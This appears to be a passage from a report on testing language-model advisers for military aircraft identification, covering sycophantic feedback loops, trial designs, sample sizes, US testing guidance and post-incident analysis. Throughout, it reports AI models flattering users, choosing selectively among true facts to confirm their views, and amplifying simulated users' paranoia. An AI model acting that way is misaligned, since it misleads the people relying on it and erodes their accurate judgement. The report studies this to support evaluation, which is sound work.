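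The average is still 60%, so the officers as a group have learned nothing, but each officer is now more certain of one answer or the other. If the aircraft was an airliner and the reports had reflected that, only 20 officers would have seen an alarming report, and the average would have fallen to 39%.

Batista and Griffiths prove that the average does not change for any number of hypotheses, and show that someone who repeatedly receives evidence typical of one hypothesis becomes increasingly certain of it. Their argument does not assume that the person is lazy or wants to be right, so a course in critical thinking would not remove the problem. Telling officers how the model chooses its evidence might help more.

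In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated conversations between a chatbot and a rational user. In each of 100 rounds, the user voiced an opinion, the chatbot replied with one piece of evidence, and the user updated their belief. The researchers counted how often users became at least 99% sure of something false. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, but it happened in half of the conversations with one that always flattered and could invent evidence. Even a chatbot that flattered in only 10% of its replies raised the rate significantly.

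Warning the users that the chatbot might be sycophantic made these failures much rarer but did not eliminate them. When the chatbot flattered them in 10% to 50% of its replies, warned users were still worse off than with an impartial one. At higher rates, they tended to notice the flattery. A warning may protect real people less, because these users knew exactly how a sycophantic chatbot would choose its replies, and no officer will know that.

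Restricting the chatbot to true statements also helped only partly, because it could still choose which truths to mention. An evaluator who checks every answer for factual errors could therefore still miss a loop. Warned users did worse with this truthful chatbot than with the one that invented evidence, perhaps because selective truth is harder to detect.

### The rule-discovery experiment

Batista and Griffiths tested their argument on 557 people with a version of a classic psychology task. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and tried to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers must be even. Most people guess something narrower, such as "increases by 2". In each of three rounds, participants stated their guess and rated its chance of being right from 0 to 100. After each of the first two rounds, an AI agent based on GPT-5.1 showed them a new sequence.

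The researchers randomly assigned participants to five versions of the agent. One version chose sequences that fitted the person's guess, such as 8-10-12 for "increases by 2". Another chose sequences that broke it, such as 2-8-14. A third took random even numbers from a prepared list, regardless of the person's guess. The default version had no instructions about how to choose sequences.

| How the agent chose sequences | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
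|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To break the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Default | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

The fifth version, which had instructions to validate people's thinking enthusiastically, led 11.8% of participants to the rule.

The default agent made people slightly more confident, though very few of them found the rule. The few who succeeded don't fully account for the increase. Among people who never found the rule, confidence rose by 10.5 points with the agent that fitted their guesses and fell by 15.8 points with the agent that contradicted those guesses.

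The results on confidence are stronger than some of those on discovery. The difference in discovery rates between fitting and breaking the guess (8.4% against 14.1%) could easily be chance. Batista and Griffiths call the default agent statistically equivalent to the one that fitted guesses, but they allowed a margin of 11.9 percentage points, which is larger than the gap would have been if nobody had found the rule with the default agent. The comparison between the default agent and random numbers was exploratory, but the gap is large, somewhere between 13 and 34 points.

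People also dropped out unevenly. Final confidence ratings were missing for 16.1% of the random-number group and 1.8% of the group whose guesses the agent confirmed. Even if the same share of the random-number group had left without a final guess, and all of them would have failed, about 25% of that group would still have found the rule. Uneven dropout is therefore a poor explanation for the main result.

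The comparison with random numbers is the most useful one for an evaluator because it removes the person's influence on the evidence, but it shows only that this influence matters. The agent responded to which rule people stated, but the design did not make it respond to how firmly they stated it. Two replies per person also left little time for confidence to build on itself. A trial to detect a loop needs longer conversations and a record of both parties at every turn.

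### Breaking one direction at a time

If a loop is operating, blocking influence in either direction between model and operator should stop the growth. Four designs do this in different ways, and each needs a comparison group that talks to the model normally. Before the first message and after the last, officers use a window the model cannot read to record how likely they think it is that the aircraft is hostile.

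The clearest measure is the distance between officers who begin with opposite views of the same aircraft. If two officers start with leans of +1 and −1, an ordinary conversation in the linear model moves them to +1.43 and −1.43, so the gap grows from 2 to 2.86. If influence in either direction is blocked, the gap stays at 2. Useful information from the model will narrow the gap in every group, so the gap can shrink in all of them even while a loop is running. The evidence for a loop is therefore the difference in the gap between groups.

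**Hiding the officer's view.** To isolate the officer's influence on the model, software removes the officer's opinion from each message before the model reads it. The filter has to catch questions that imply a view, such as "What is it likely to target?" If the gap ends up as wide as in ordinary conversations, the officers' views were not driving the answers, which is evidence against a loop. However, the filter removes any real evidence in those views, and officers may lose patience with a model that seems to ignore them. The comparison group's messages should go through the same software with the opinions left in, so that both groups have the same delays and rewording.

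One way to test for a loop is to withhold the model's answers. Officers write to the model as usual, but the software holds back every answer until they have committed to an identification. This blocks the model's influence and shows how far officers convince themselves by writing about a suspicion. If they become just as certain without the answers, the loop is not the cause. But officers also lose any useful information the model would have given them, and few people will write six messages without a reply. A milder version withholds each answer only until the officer has recorded a current view. This leaves the loop intact but measures how much each answer changes the officer's view. In both versions, committing to a view may make officers less willing to change it later.

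**Yoked advice.** The software records the model's answers in one officer's session and shows them to another officer who is assessing the same aircraft. The second officer gets real advice of the same length and tone, but the model wrote it in response to the first officer. If the partners are chosen at random, the advice will support the second officer's view in some sessions and oppose it in others, without systematically following it. A gap as wide as in the original sessions would count against a loop.

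Pairing officers who already agree would spoil this test, because the first officer's loop would have made the advice steadily more one-sided, and that advice would push the second officer the same way. The main side effect of yoking is that the answers may not fit the second officer's questions, which could lead that officer to dismiss them. Letting both officers choose from a fixed list of questions in a fixed order would solve this but make the trial less realistic.

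The rule-discovery experiment would have been better with a yoked group, in which people saw sequences that the default agent had chosen for someone else. Random even numbers are independent of the person's guess, but they also look more surprising than the default agent's sequences and rule out more wrong answers. A yoked group would have separated the effect of independence from the effects of these other differences. Many people make the same first guess, though, so the borrowed sequences would often have confirmed it anyway.

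A trial can test for a feedback loop by randomizing single turns. At each turn, the software randomly shows the officer either the model's ordinary answer or one generated from the same conversation with the officer's opinions removed. There is a loop only if officers write more firmly after the ordinary answer and the model gives more support after a firmer message. Every session provides several comparisons, so this design needs fewer crews than the others.

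The altered answers can make the model contradict itself, which may reduce officers' trust in it. They also interrupt any feedback loop that is building up. If half of the answers are altered, the chance that an officer's next six are all unaltered is only 1 in 64. Altering one answer in five raises this to about one in four. Each altered answer also affects the rest of the conversation, so the analysis should concentrate on the message right after it.

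### Confidence that rises without accuracy

The sign of a feedback loop in the records is confidence that rises from turn to turn while accuracy does not. For example, officers might be 75% sure and right 75% of the time after the first exchange, then 90% sure but still right only 75% of the time after the fifth.

Counting changed identifications would miss this, because these officers keep the same answer but hold it more firmly. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu and Jobanputra (2025) measured changes of view and changes in how strongly people held their views separately, in an experiment with 304 people. Very confident AI answers tended to change the strength of people's views but reversed fewer of them. An evaluator who recorded only reversals could wrongly conclude that a confident model had little influence.

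Several other processes can look like a loop, and the table shows what each would produce.

| Explanation | Confidence in later turns | Accuracy in later turns | Effect of hiding the officer's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback loop | Higher | Same or lower | Confidence rises less |
| Learning from the model | Higher | Higher | Both still rise |
| Overconfident model | Higher | Same | Little change |
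| Fatigue | Uncertain | Lower | Little change |
| Harder cases | Often lower | Lower | Little change |

Model overconfidence is the easiest thing to mistake for a feedback loop. If every answer from the model includes "almost certainly", officers may become surer each time, even though their views don't affect its answers. The records of confidence and accuracy look the same in both cases, so the evaluator has to block one direction of influence between model and officer to tell them apart.

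Harder cases can distort comparisons between exchanges because officers choose how long to talk. They settle easy aircraft in one exchange and keep asking about difficult ones, so the average after the sixth exchange covers different aircraft from the average after the first. Comparing turns only within the same conversation helps, as does randomizing the number of exchanges an officer gets. Fatigue also lowers the quality of the judgments officers make before discussing an aircraft with the model. If the order of the aircraft is random and these first judgments stay equally accurate all day, fatigue is an unlikely explanation.

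Learning and a feedback loop can occur together. If useful answers raise accuracy by 5 points while confidence rises by 15, the gain in accuracy leaves 10 points of the gain in confidence unexplained.

### How often real conversations form a loop

So far, the evidence for a complete loop comes mostly from simulations. *Technological folie à deux* (2025), a study of chatbots and mental illness, reports 300 conversations between GPT-4o-mini and simulated users. The chatbot and the users increased each other's paranoia. But a language model playing a paranoid person may be much easier to influence than a real person with paranoia.

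*Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a model and a person each changed position when they debated. Most of the 266 participants debated a controversial topic with GPT-4o for at least ten minutes, and the rest read a statement opposing their view. On a five-point scale, the model's position moved by an average of 1.19 points during the debates, usually toward the person's. People who debated moved by an average of 0.87 points, but those who only read a statement moved by 0.75. When the model had personal information about the participant, the model moved by 1.48 points and the person by 0.93.

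In the linear model, b was large and a was close to zero, so little could build up. This is good evidence that a pliable model does not always create a loop. The result may not apply to officers, because people hold firm opinions on controversial topics but may know very little about an unidentified aircraft. The researchers also instructed the model to begin by opposing each participant, whereas a loop usually begins with agreement.

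Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment gives another reason for caution. Their ordinary chatbot brought people with opposite leanings closer together, and accuracy rose along with certainty on tasks with a correct answer, which looks more like learning than a loop. The chatbot's bias also grew little, if at all, during the chats. In its first reply to a standard opening message, the chatbot was 23 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the person's leaning, compared with 29 points over whole conversations. For the more sycophantic version, the figures were 66 and 59. The chats lasted about three minutes, so they are weak evidence about an officer who discusses the same aircraft for an hour. The results also do not rule out a weak loop whose effect was smaller than that of the useful information.

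### Loops that run through training data

A loop can also pass through different people. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) asked 50 people whether groups of faces looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the groups were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. An image classifier trained on their answers gave that answer 65% of the time. It exaggerated the bias because the human answers were noisy, so leaning toward the more common answer improved its predictions.

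A new group then judged each face before seeing the classifier's answer. These first answers were "more sad" 49.9% of the time at the start, 56.3% on average while the group worked with the classifier, and 61.4% in the last block of trials. A similar chain of only people did not increase the bias.

This experiment does not demonstrate a loop within a conversation, because each person's answers had no effect on the advice that person received. It also ended with the third group and did not train another classifier on that group's answers. In terms of the four designs, it shows that the machine strongly influenced people, but that only earlier participants influenced the machine.

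In another experiment, Glickman and Sharot had people estimate what share of moving dots went to the right. An algorithm that always overestimated the share made people's own estimates drift upward, from 0.6 to 2.7 points too high. An accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. People apparently learned from whatever advice they received, so this tendency can help or harm a crew, depending on the model. They also thought the biased algorithm had influenced them less than the accurate one, although the effects were equally large. Officers' own accounts are therefore weak evidence that a model has not influenced them.

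Glickman and Sharot repeated parts of their work with new participants and got similar results. Other researchers have mostly tested how machines influence people. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* used simulated AI recommendations that either reinforced or challenged gender stereotypes, and people's decisions moved in the direction of the advice. A second experiment with groups twice as large confirmed this. Nobody appears to have independently repeated the full chain from people to machine to new people.

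*Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* measures how often people keep making a biased AI's mistakes after they stop receiving its recommendations. Participants classified tissue samples first with the recommendations and then without them. A military trial could add a similar test by ending with a set of aircraft that officers assess without the model. If they still make its typical errors, its influence has outlasted the conversation, and crews who switch to another version of the model halfway through a trial will bring those errors with them.

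The slower loop matters to any service that retrains its model on officers' accepted identifications. During the trial, the evaluator can prevent it by keeping the model version fixed. Afterwards, before training on the identifications, the service should check them against what the aircraft turned out to be, because officers may have accepted the model's mistakes.

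## Choosing sample sizes and fitting the comparisons into a test program

Each design described so far produces a difference between groups, such as 24% error against 14%. The reliability of that difference depends mostly on the number of crews and less on the number of aircraft they assess.

### Why 240 decisions count for about 83

Suppose 12 crews each assess 20 aircraft, for a total of 240 decisions. The officers in a crew share training, habits and an opinion of the model. A crew that trusts the model too readily will do so repeatedly, so evaluators learn less about crews in general from its tenth error than from the first error of a crew they haven't tested before.

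Let r be the correlation between two decisions by the same crew. It is 0 if crews are all alike and 1 if each crew gets either everything right or everything wrong. With n decisions per crew, the variance of an average is larger than it would be for independent decisions by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (n − 1)r

With n = 20 and r = 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. The 240 decisions therefore carry as much information as 240 ÷ 2.9 ≈ 83 independent ones.

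Having each crew assess more aircraft helps only a little. If the same 12 crews assessed 100 aircraft each, their 1,200 decisions would be equivalent to about 110 independent ones. The effective number could never exceed 12 ÷ 0.1 = 120, however many aircraft they assessed. Doubling the number of crews, with the same number of aircraft per crew, doubles the effective number of decisions.

r is a guess until someone has measured it. With an average error rate of 19%, r = 0.1 means that the crews' long-run error rates have a standard deviation of about 12 points, a wide spread. If the standard deviation were 6 points, r would be about 0.02 and the 240 decisions would be equivalent to roughly 170 independent ones. An earlier exercise with the same kind of crews is the best source for r, but a dozen crews give only a rough estimate, so it helps to calculate the sample size for several values of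 r.

### Comparing two conditions with 12 crews

In the invented table used earlier, crews with the standard model made 24% errors under the ordinary procedure and 14% with an independent check. Suppose six crews follow each procedure. Each group makes 120 decisions, worth about 41.4 independent ones, and the standard error of the difference is

√[(0.24 × 0.76 + 0.14 × 0.86) ÷ 41.4] ≈ 0.086, or 8.6 points.

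The 95% margin is about twice the standard error, or 17 points. A trial that found a 10-point reduction in error would therefore be compatible with a check that reduces error by 27 points and with one that increases it by 7. If the true difference is 10 points, the trial has only about a 21% chance of finding a statistically significant difference, which is its power.

If every crew instead assesses 10 aircraft under each procedure, a good crew is good in both conditions and the differences between crews cancel out. The standard error falls to

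√[(0.24 × 0.76 + 0.14 × 0.86) × (1 − 0.1) ÷ 120] ≈ 0.048, or about 5 points.

This calculation assumes that the check helps every crew equally, that the first session does not affect the second, and that the two sets of aircraft are equally hard. Even then, power is only about 50%. Reaching 80%, the usual target, would take about 22 crews working both ways, or about 70 if each crew worked only one way.

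### Order and learning effects

Between sessions, crews get used to the simulator, get tired, and form opinions about the model. Suppose crews improve by 4 points between their first and second sessions. If they all start with the standard model and then switch to the less sycophantic one, a true benefit of 9 points will look like 13. If a random half of the crews start with the new model instead, the two halves will show benefits of 13 and 5 points, which average to the correct 9.

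No crew should assess the same aircraft twice, because officers will remember it. The evaluator can prepare two sets of aircraft and swap them between crews, so each set appears equally often with each model.

Habits that carry over from one procedure to the next can bias the estimate even when the order is balanced. Suppose crews that start with the independent check keep looking at the raw data afterwards, and so keep half of its benefit. Their error rate under the ordinary procedure is 19% instead of 24%, and the check appears to remove only 5 points. Crews that start with the ordinary procedure show the full 10-point reduction, so the average is 7.5 points. Analyzing only the first sessions would avoid this bias, but the standard error would then be nearly 10 points. A trial of this size therefore cannot show convincingly that nothing carried over.

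The crossed trial avoids this by keeping each crew on one procedure and changing only the model between sessions. The loss is smaller than it seems, because the comparison between models still has the lower standard error. For a drop from 24% to 15%, that error is also about 4.8 points. A few unscored practice aircraft at the start of each session would reduce the learning effect and let crews adjust to the new version.

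### What it costs to detect an interaction

An interaction needs far more data, because all four error rates contribute to its uncertainty. For a 7-point interaction with error rates of 24%, 14%, 15% and 12%, the number of independent decisions required in each of the four cells is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.182 + 0.120 + 0.128 + 0.106) ÷ 0.07² ≈ 860.

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, the 0.84 gives 80% power, and the numbers in the second bracket are p(1 − p) for each error rate p. The total is about 3,440 independent decisions. If each crew worked in only one cell and assessed 20 aircraft, the design effect would raise the requirement to about 500 crews.

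Changing the model within each crew reduces this to about 155 crews, even though the procedure still differs between crews, because each crew supplies its own estimate of the model's effect. If each crew assessed 100 aircraft over two days, 32 crews would be enough.

Those 32 crews would have only about a 56% chance of detecting the check's larger 10-point effect with the standard model, because that comparison is between different crews. The figure of 32 is also optimistic because it assumes that the new model helps all crews following the same procedure equally. If its benefit varied between them with a standard deviation of 10 points, the power to detect the interaction would fall from about 80% to 37%, and the trial would again need more crews.

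The table shows roughly what each question requires for 80% power.

| Question | Sample needed | Where to ask it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the officer's stated view add 18 points to the model's error rate? | About 22 messages, each run many times | Replay |
| Does a new procedure halve the acceptance of wrong advice, from 30% to 15%? | 60 officers, 40 aircraft each | Prepared advice |
| Does the check remove 10 points of team error? | 22 crews working both ways, or 70 working one way | Simulator |
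| Does the check's benefit depend on the model, by 7 points? | 155 crews with 20 aircraft each, or 32 with 100 | Simulator |
| Do two conditions differ by 24 points? | 12 crews, six in each condition | Field exercise |

The first row assumes that the effect of a stated view varies between messages with a standard deviation of 30 points. The second row uses only the decisions in which wrong advice contradicts a right first answer. If 20% of the advice is wrong and officers' first answers are right 80% of the time, that leaves 384 of the 2,400 decisions.

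A field exercise with 12 crews can therefore detect only very large differences. In the example, the check would have to eliminate every error to lower the error rate by 24 points. The exercise can still help answer questions that need no comparison, such as whether crews carry out the required check when they are busy and whether their messages resemble those in the replay. It can also reveal a large mismatch with the simulator. If all 12 crews follow the ordinary procedure and the true error rate is 24%, the measured rate will usually be between 15% and 33%, so a result of 50% would show that the simulation was missing something.

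### A statistical model with crews, scenarios and runs

The formulas above treat crews as the only source of correlation, but a difficult aircraft also causes errors in many crews at once. A mixed model, which combines fixed effects with terms for random variation, can handle both. For a yes-or-no error, it might be:

log odds of error = baseline + model + procedure + model × procedure + session + crew + scenario + run

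The first five terms are fixed numbers that the analysis estimates. "Session" accounts for the effects of learning and fatigue. The last three terms are random, meaning the analysis treats these crews, aircraft and model runs as samples from a larger population and estimates how much each kind varies.

- **Crew.** Some crews make more errors than others in every condition. If crews also differ in how much the new model helps them, the analysis needs a second crew term for that difference.
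- **Scenario.** Some aircraft are harder than others, and the new model may help with some and not with others. If its benefit varies between aircraft with a standard deviation of 20 points, a trial with 20 aircraft cannot have a standard error below 20 ÷ √20 ≈ 4.5 points, however many crews take part.
- **Run.** In a live session, the model answers each message only once, so the analysis cannot distinguish variation between runs from other chance events. An evaluator can measure it by replaying each message many times, or by showing one recorded answer to several officers.

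Counting 20 runs of one message as 20 messages is the same mistake as counting 20 decisions by one crew as 20 crews. With the 30-point variation assumed in the table, the standard error for 20 messages cannot fall below 6.7 points, however many times the model runs each one. With 200 messages, the limit is 2.1 points.

The estimates are in log odds, so the analyst should use the fitted model to predict the error rate in each of the four cells, then subtract those rates to get differences in percentage points. With only 12 crews, software may estimate the variation between crews as zero and greatly overstate the certainty of the results. The analyst can guard against this by calculating one error rate per crew and comparing the observed difference between groups with the differences other random assignments would have produced. There are 924 ways to split 12 crews into two groups of six. If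 only 20 of them give a difference at least as large as the observed one, chance is unlikely to explain it.

### A program in four stages

A sensible program starts with the cheapest and most controlled test and adds realism at each stage, because no single trial is both fully controlled and fully realistic.

| Stage | What the evaluator controls | What is missing | Typical scale |
|---|---|---|---|
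| Replay | Everything the model reads | Officers' reactions | 200 messages, no crews |
| Prepared advice | The advice and its wording | Officers' own questions | 60 officers |
| Crossed simulator trial | The model, the procedure and the aircraft | Real danger, fatigue and commanders | 32 crews |
| Field exercise | One randomized choice | Control over almost everything else | 12 crews |

**Replay** comes first because it can reject a model before any crew spends a day on a trial. Its realism depends on where the messages come from, so the first set should come from officers using an earlier model on similar tasks. Passing a replay is weak evidence that the team will do well. CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025), a think tank report on military testing, warns that technical measures of a system may not correlate directly with operational performance, and recommends that testers, operators and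 program offices keep revising the measures together.

The replay also supplies the model's real mistakes for the second stage, **prepared advice**. In this stage each officer works alone at a laptop, so testing 60 officers can cost less than testing 12 crews in the field. It gives a clean measurement of how often officers accept advice, but only when they cannot ask questions. If they accept almost all wrong advice even with ample time and clear evidence on the screen, the service should change the procedure or the display before paying for a simulator.

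In the **crossed simulator trial**, officers and the model respond to each other for the first time. Only this stage can measure the interaction, and only it has enough conversation to test for a feedback loop by randomizing single answers. Simulators can reproduce workload fairly well, but officers know that nobody will die. The evaluator should use the results to write down a prediction for the field exercise, such as an error rate of 24% under the ordinary procedure.

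The **field exercise** then tests that prediction. Commanders will rarely let an evaluator rearrange the exercise, but they may accept one small randomized component. For example, after the first officer has reported, software could randomly select half of the aircraft for an independent check by a second officer. Because the first officer cannot know which reports will be checked, the difference in final errors between checked and unchecked aircraft shows how many mistakes the second officer corrects. It does not show whether first officers would take less care if they expected a check every time.

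One exercise of this kind has a standard error of about 5 points. Pooling the results of four exercises with different crews would halve it, provided the check's benefit does not change much with the model. The messages recorded in each exercise can also replace the older ones in the replay.

### What the US guidance advises

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) supports much of this program, though it leaves the testing of generative AI to later editions. It calls evaluations based only on observed outcomes insufficient for human-machine teams, because a test covers too few of the conditions a team will meet. Testers also have to find out whether a good decision had valid reasons. The guidebook's measures for the human side include trust calibration, automation bias and algorithm aversion, but it does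 not explain how to distinguish these from a fault in the model, or how many crews a trial needs.

According to the guidebook, test plans should identify person-in-the-loop simulations as early as possible, and the instruments that record the system's decisions will probably have to be built into the system. The guidebook also warns that default contract language on "data" and "software" may not cover a model or its training and test data. The service should therefore negotiate access to these, and the right to keep one model version fixed throughout a trial, before it signs the contract.

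The guidebook also summarizes the human-systems integration framework (2024) of the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. The framework has 13 concepts, arranged around the steps of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Several of them bear directly on a team trial:

- For trust and reliance, testers should measure trust across operational conditions and compare it with the system's performance.
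- For boundary awareness, they should evaluate what users know about the system's limitations.
- For situational awareness, they should use measures "beyond self-report", and leave the measurement out of the plan if nobody will pay for it properly.
- For training quality, they should test representative users, "not engineers, contractors, or 'golden' crews".

The choice of crews affects the sample size as well as the realism. Hand-picked crews resemble each other, so they give a low value of r. A trial planned with that value will be too small for ordinary crews.

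The guidebook and the program above differ somewhat on simulation. The guidebook describes current simulations as not ready for mission-informed testing of AI (testing under realistic mission conditions). This is a strong reason not to field a model on simulator results alone, but a weaker objection to comparing two versions of a model in a simulator, since many of the simulator's flaws affect both equally. The comparison would still mislead if, for example, simulated radar tracks were much cleaner than real ones and the two versions handled noise differently.

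Helmer, Boardman and colleagues (2024), in *Human-centred test and evaluation of military AI*, argue that users should take part throughout a system's life, and that traditional human factors methods need adapting for systems that require monitoring after deployment. The guidebook also recommends fielding a system in phases, starting with a limited rollout or selected users. A service that does this could choose at random which units get the new model first. Until the other units receive it, the service could make a randomized comparison between the two groups at very little extra cost.

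### The 30-day requirement

Testing on this scale takes time, and current policy allows little. In its AI strategy of January 9, the Department of War (2026) ordered its digital and AI office to set up a delivery schedule with vendors that "enables the latest models to be deployed within 30 days of public release". Ability to meet this schedule must be a primary criterion in buying models. The strategy lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" to rapid fielding and creates a board that can waive requirements not set by statute. The board could presumably waive the department's own testing rules, such as the Department of Defense manual on AI-enabled systems.

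War on the Rocks argues that compressing evaluation into 30 days defeats its purpose, because nobody will have mapped how the model fails. It attributes a similar one-month mandate to the presidential memorandum of June 5, but that document, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), contains no such figure and asks only that frontier models be available "without delay". The memorandum also orders standardized test methods for national security AI, which were due for internal review by early October.

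Deployments have been slower than the strategy demands, though much faster than they used to be. Microsoft took 18 months to make GPT-4 available in its top-secret government cloud, according to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD’s AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026). More recently, OpenAI said ChatGPT would join the Pentagon's AI portal in early July (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*), but officials announced its arrival on August 31 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Evaluators should not count on such delays, because they may come from contracts or security reviews and leave no extra time with the model.

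A replay fits easily into 30 days, and prepared advice fits if the officers and laptops are already booked. The crossed trial almost certainly does not fit, because 32 crews working two days each on four simulators would take 16 of the roughly 21 working days, leaving about five to check the model versions and analyze the results.

Before the new model appears, the evaluator can do all the work that does not depend on it, including recording messages, having experienced officers vet the aircraft, writing the procedures, estimating r and collecting results with the current model. The larger trials can then run on their own schedule, perhaps once a year, and concentrate on the procedure. If a service replaces its model every few months, an estimate of one version's contribution may be out of date before the report is finished, but a check that works with two quite different versions has a fair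 chance of working with a third.

The strategy also leaves some room for testing, since it calls for continuous field experimentation and for measures of usage and mission impact. Future funding will depend largely on those measures. Usage is a poor guide, since officers may keep using a model because it agrees with them. A randomized rollout would provide much better evidence of mission impact. The strategy also calls for systems with replaceable components, which would make such a test easier because software that can easily swap its model can run two versions with the same interface.

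The strategy does not explicitly require every task to move to the new model on the same day. A service could allow the new model for drafting and summarizing within 30 days while keeping the tested version for identifying aircraft. It is unclear whether commanders would accept this under a policy that treats speed as decisive.

### What to repeat after a model update

The guidebook recommends reevaluating a system's overall performance after deliberate changes to its model, and keeping test teams in place after fielding to do this. The evaluator cannot repeat all four stages after every change, and so has to decide in advance which changes require which tests.

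| What changed | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Model version, system prompt or safety filters | The whole replay, including calibration and the messages that contain good evidence |
| Typical mistakes, or how certain the answers sound | Prepared advice, using the new model's wrong answers |
| Sycophancy or overconfidence in the replay, by more than a set threshold | The crossed trial, or at least the two cells with the current procedure |
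| Screen, procedure or mission | Prepared advice and the crossed trial |
| Crews' training or experience with the model | Prepared advice |

The threshold has to be a change large enough for the replay to detect. With 200 messages and the variation assumed above, a replay has 80% power to detect a change of about 6 points. Detecting a 3-point change with the same power would take nearly 800 messages. If the threshold were 2 points, a 200-message replay would miss most of the changes it was meant to catch.

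The evaluator also has to know when an update has happened. The White House memorandum directs agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify a system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. A vendor might not consider a few new words in a system prompt material, but a single sentence made a chatbot more sycophantic in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment. MeriTalk reports that new procurement guidance allows officials to request information about a model's evaluations and safeguards, depending on its intended use and risk. They could ask for the vendor's own sycophancy tests in the same request.

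A simple precaution is to run the same 200 messages through the fielded model every week. A weekly test with a 5% false alarm rate would raise two or three alarms a year even if nothing had changed, so the service should first respond to an alarm by repeating the test with different messages. If the change still appears, the service can go back to the previous version while it tests the new one, provided its contract keeps the previous version available.

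## Finding the cause when the trial was not designed to show it

Many evaluators are given one score and a folder of chat logs from a trial they didn't design, or are brought in after an accident. Without randomized conditions, they have little basis for estimating how many errors a different model or procedure would have prevented, but good records can still rule out some causes of a particular error.

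### Five steps after the event

Suppose an officer in an exercise consulted a language model about a scheduled airliner and then reported the airliner as an attacker. The evaluator can work through the case in five steps.

1. Reconstruct what the officer knew and believed before the advice. Radio calls, messages to colleagues and the order in which the officer opened screens are the best sources. The officer's memory is weaker evidence, because the officer now knows how the case ended.
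2. Establish whether the advice was wrong. The evaluator should ask both whether it matched the real aircraft and whether it followed from the data the model had. If the transponder feed was down, "probably hostile" may have been a reasonable answer, and the main fault was in the feed.
3. Replay the exchange without the officer's view, using the same model version.
4. Ask whether a check was possible in the time available. The evaluator looks for evidence that contradicted the advice and measures how long other officers take to find it.
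5. Have independent reviewers assign causes, and compare their answers only after each has finished.

The second step can eliminate several causes at once. If the model correctly told the officer "airliner", the evaluator can rule out a wrong identification by the model, whether from sycophancy or lack of ability, and focus on why the officer reported something else.

An investigator trying to explain a single answer has to infer its cause from the error rates in a replay. Suppose the model calls the airliner hostile in 85 of 100 runs with the message as sent, and in 15 of 100 with the officer's view removed. At most 15 of those 85 errors would have happened anyway, so the chance that the recorded error depended on the officer's view is at least 70 ÷ 85 ≈ 82%. If the rates were 60% and 45%, the chance would be between 25% and 92%, which is too wide a range to support a finding. Both ranges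 would be somewhat wider if they allowed for uncertainty in the rates.

Even the first result does not prove sycophancy, since the model should give some weight to an experienced officer's view. If the vendor has withdrawn the model version used in the trial, a replay on its successor mainly provides evidence about the successor.

For the fourth step, the evaluator could give 20 other officers the same workload and the same advice, without telling them where the contradicting evidence is. If the original officer had 60 seconds and 19 of the 20 find the flight schedule within 30 seconds, the original officer's missed check needs an explanation. If only 8 find it within 60 seconds, the procedure relied on a check that most officers could not make in time, and blaming the original officer would be unfair.

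Knowing the outcome changes how reviewers judge a decision. Fischhoff (1975), in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight*, gave people accounts of events and told some of them how the events had ended. Those who were told rated that ending as more likely than the others did, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know it. Reviewers should therefore work in two stages. First, they read a file that ends at the moment of decision, and each records whether accepting the advice was reasonable and which checks the evidence called for. They then see the outcome and the replay, and name a cause. The files should also include similar cases that ended well, so that reviewers cannot assume they are reading about an accident.

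Two reviewers will agree on some cases by chance. Suppose they sort 40 errors and agree on 28, or 70%. If each blames the model in 50% of cases, the officer in 30% and neither clearly in 20%, they would agree by chance in 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 38% of cases. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, is then (0.70 − 0.38) ÷ (1 − 0.38) ≈ 0.52, or about half of the possible agreement beyond chance. One reviewer's label would therefore be a weak basis for a contract dispute. Higher agreement would be reassuring, but reviewers with the same background can make the same mistake.

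### What the records leave out

Officers choose when to ask for help, and they tend to ask about harder cases. In the invented figures below, the model reduces the error rate on hard aircraft from 40% to 30% and makes no difference on easy ones.

| | Officer asked the model | Officer did not ask |
|---|---|---|
| Easy aircraft | 1 error in 20 | 4 errors in 80 |
| Hard aircraft | 24 errors in 80 | 8 errors in 20 |
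| All aircraft | 25 errors in 100 | 12 errors in 100 |

An analyst with only the bottom row would conclude that the model doubles the error rate. Experienced officers can rate the difficulty of each case afterwards, without seeing the advice or the outcome, so that the evaluator can compare cases of similar difficulty. This helps, but the officer handling a case may also have asked the model for advice for reasons that nobody recorded, such as being tired.

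Agreement between officer and model is also hard to interpret. If they agreed on 95 of 100 aircraft, the officer may have followed the model, the model may have followed the officer, or both may have read the same clear track. The order of events narrows this down. An officer who radioed "probably hostile" before opening the chat did not get the idea from the model, though the model may have strengthened it. A neutral first message is weaker evidence that the officer had no view, because people do not type everything they think.

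Another gap in accident files is that they contain only failures, so an evaluator cannot tell from them whether a behavior was more common in accidents than in cases that ended well. Suppose officers skipped a check in 16 of 20 accidents, but also in 15 of 20 similar cases that ended well. Skipping the check does not distinguish the two groups, though the check might still have prevented some of the accidents.

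### Debriefs after a delayed result

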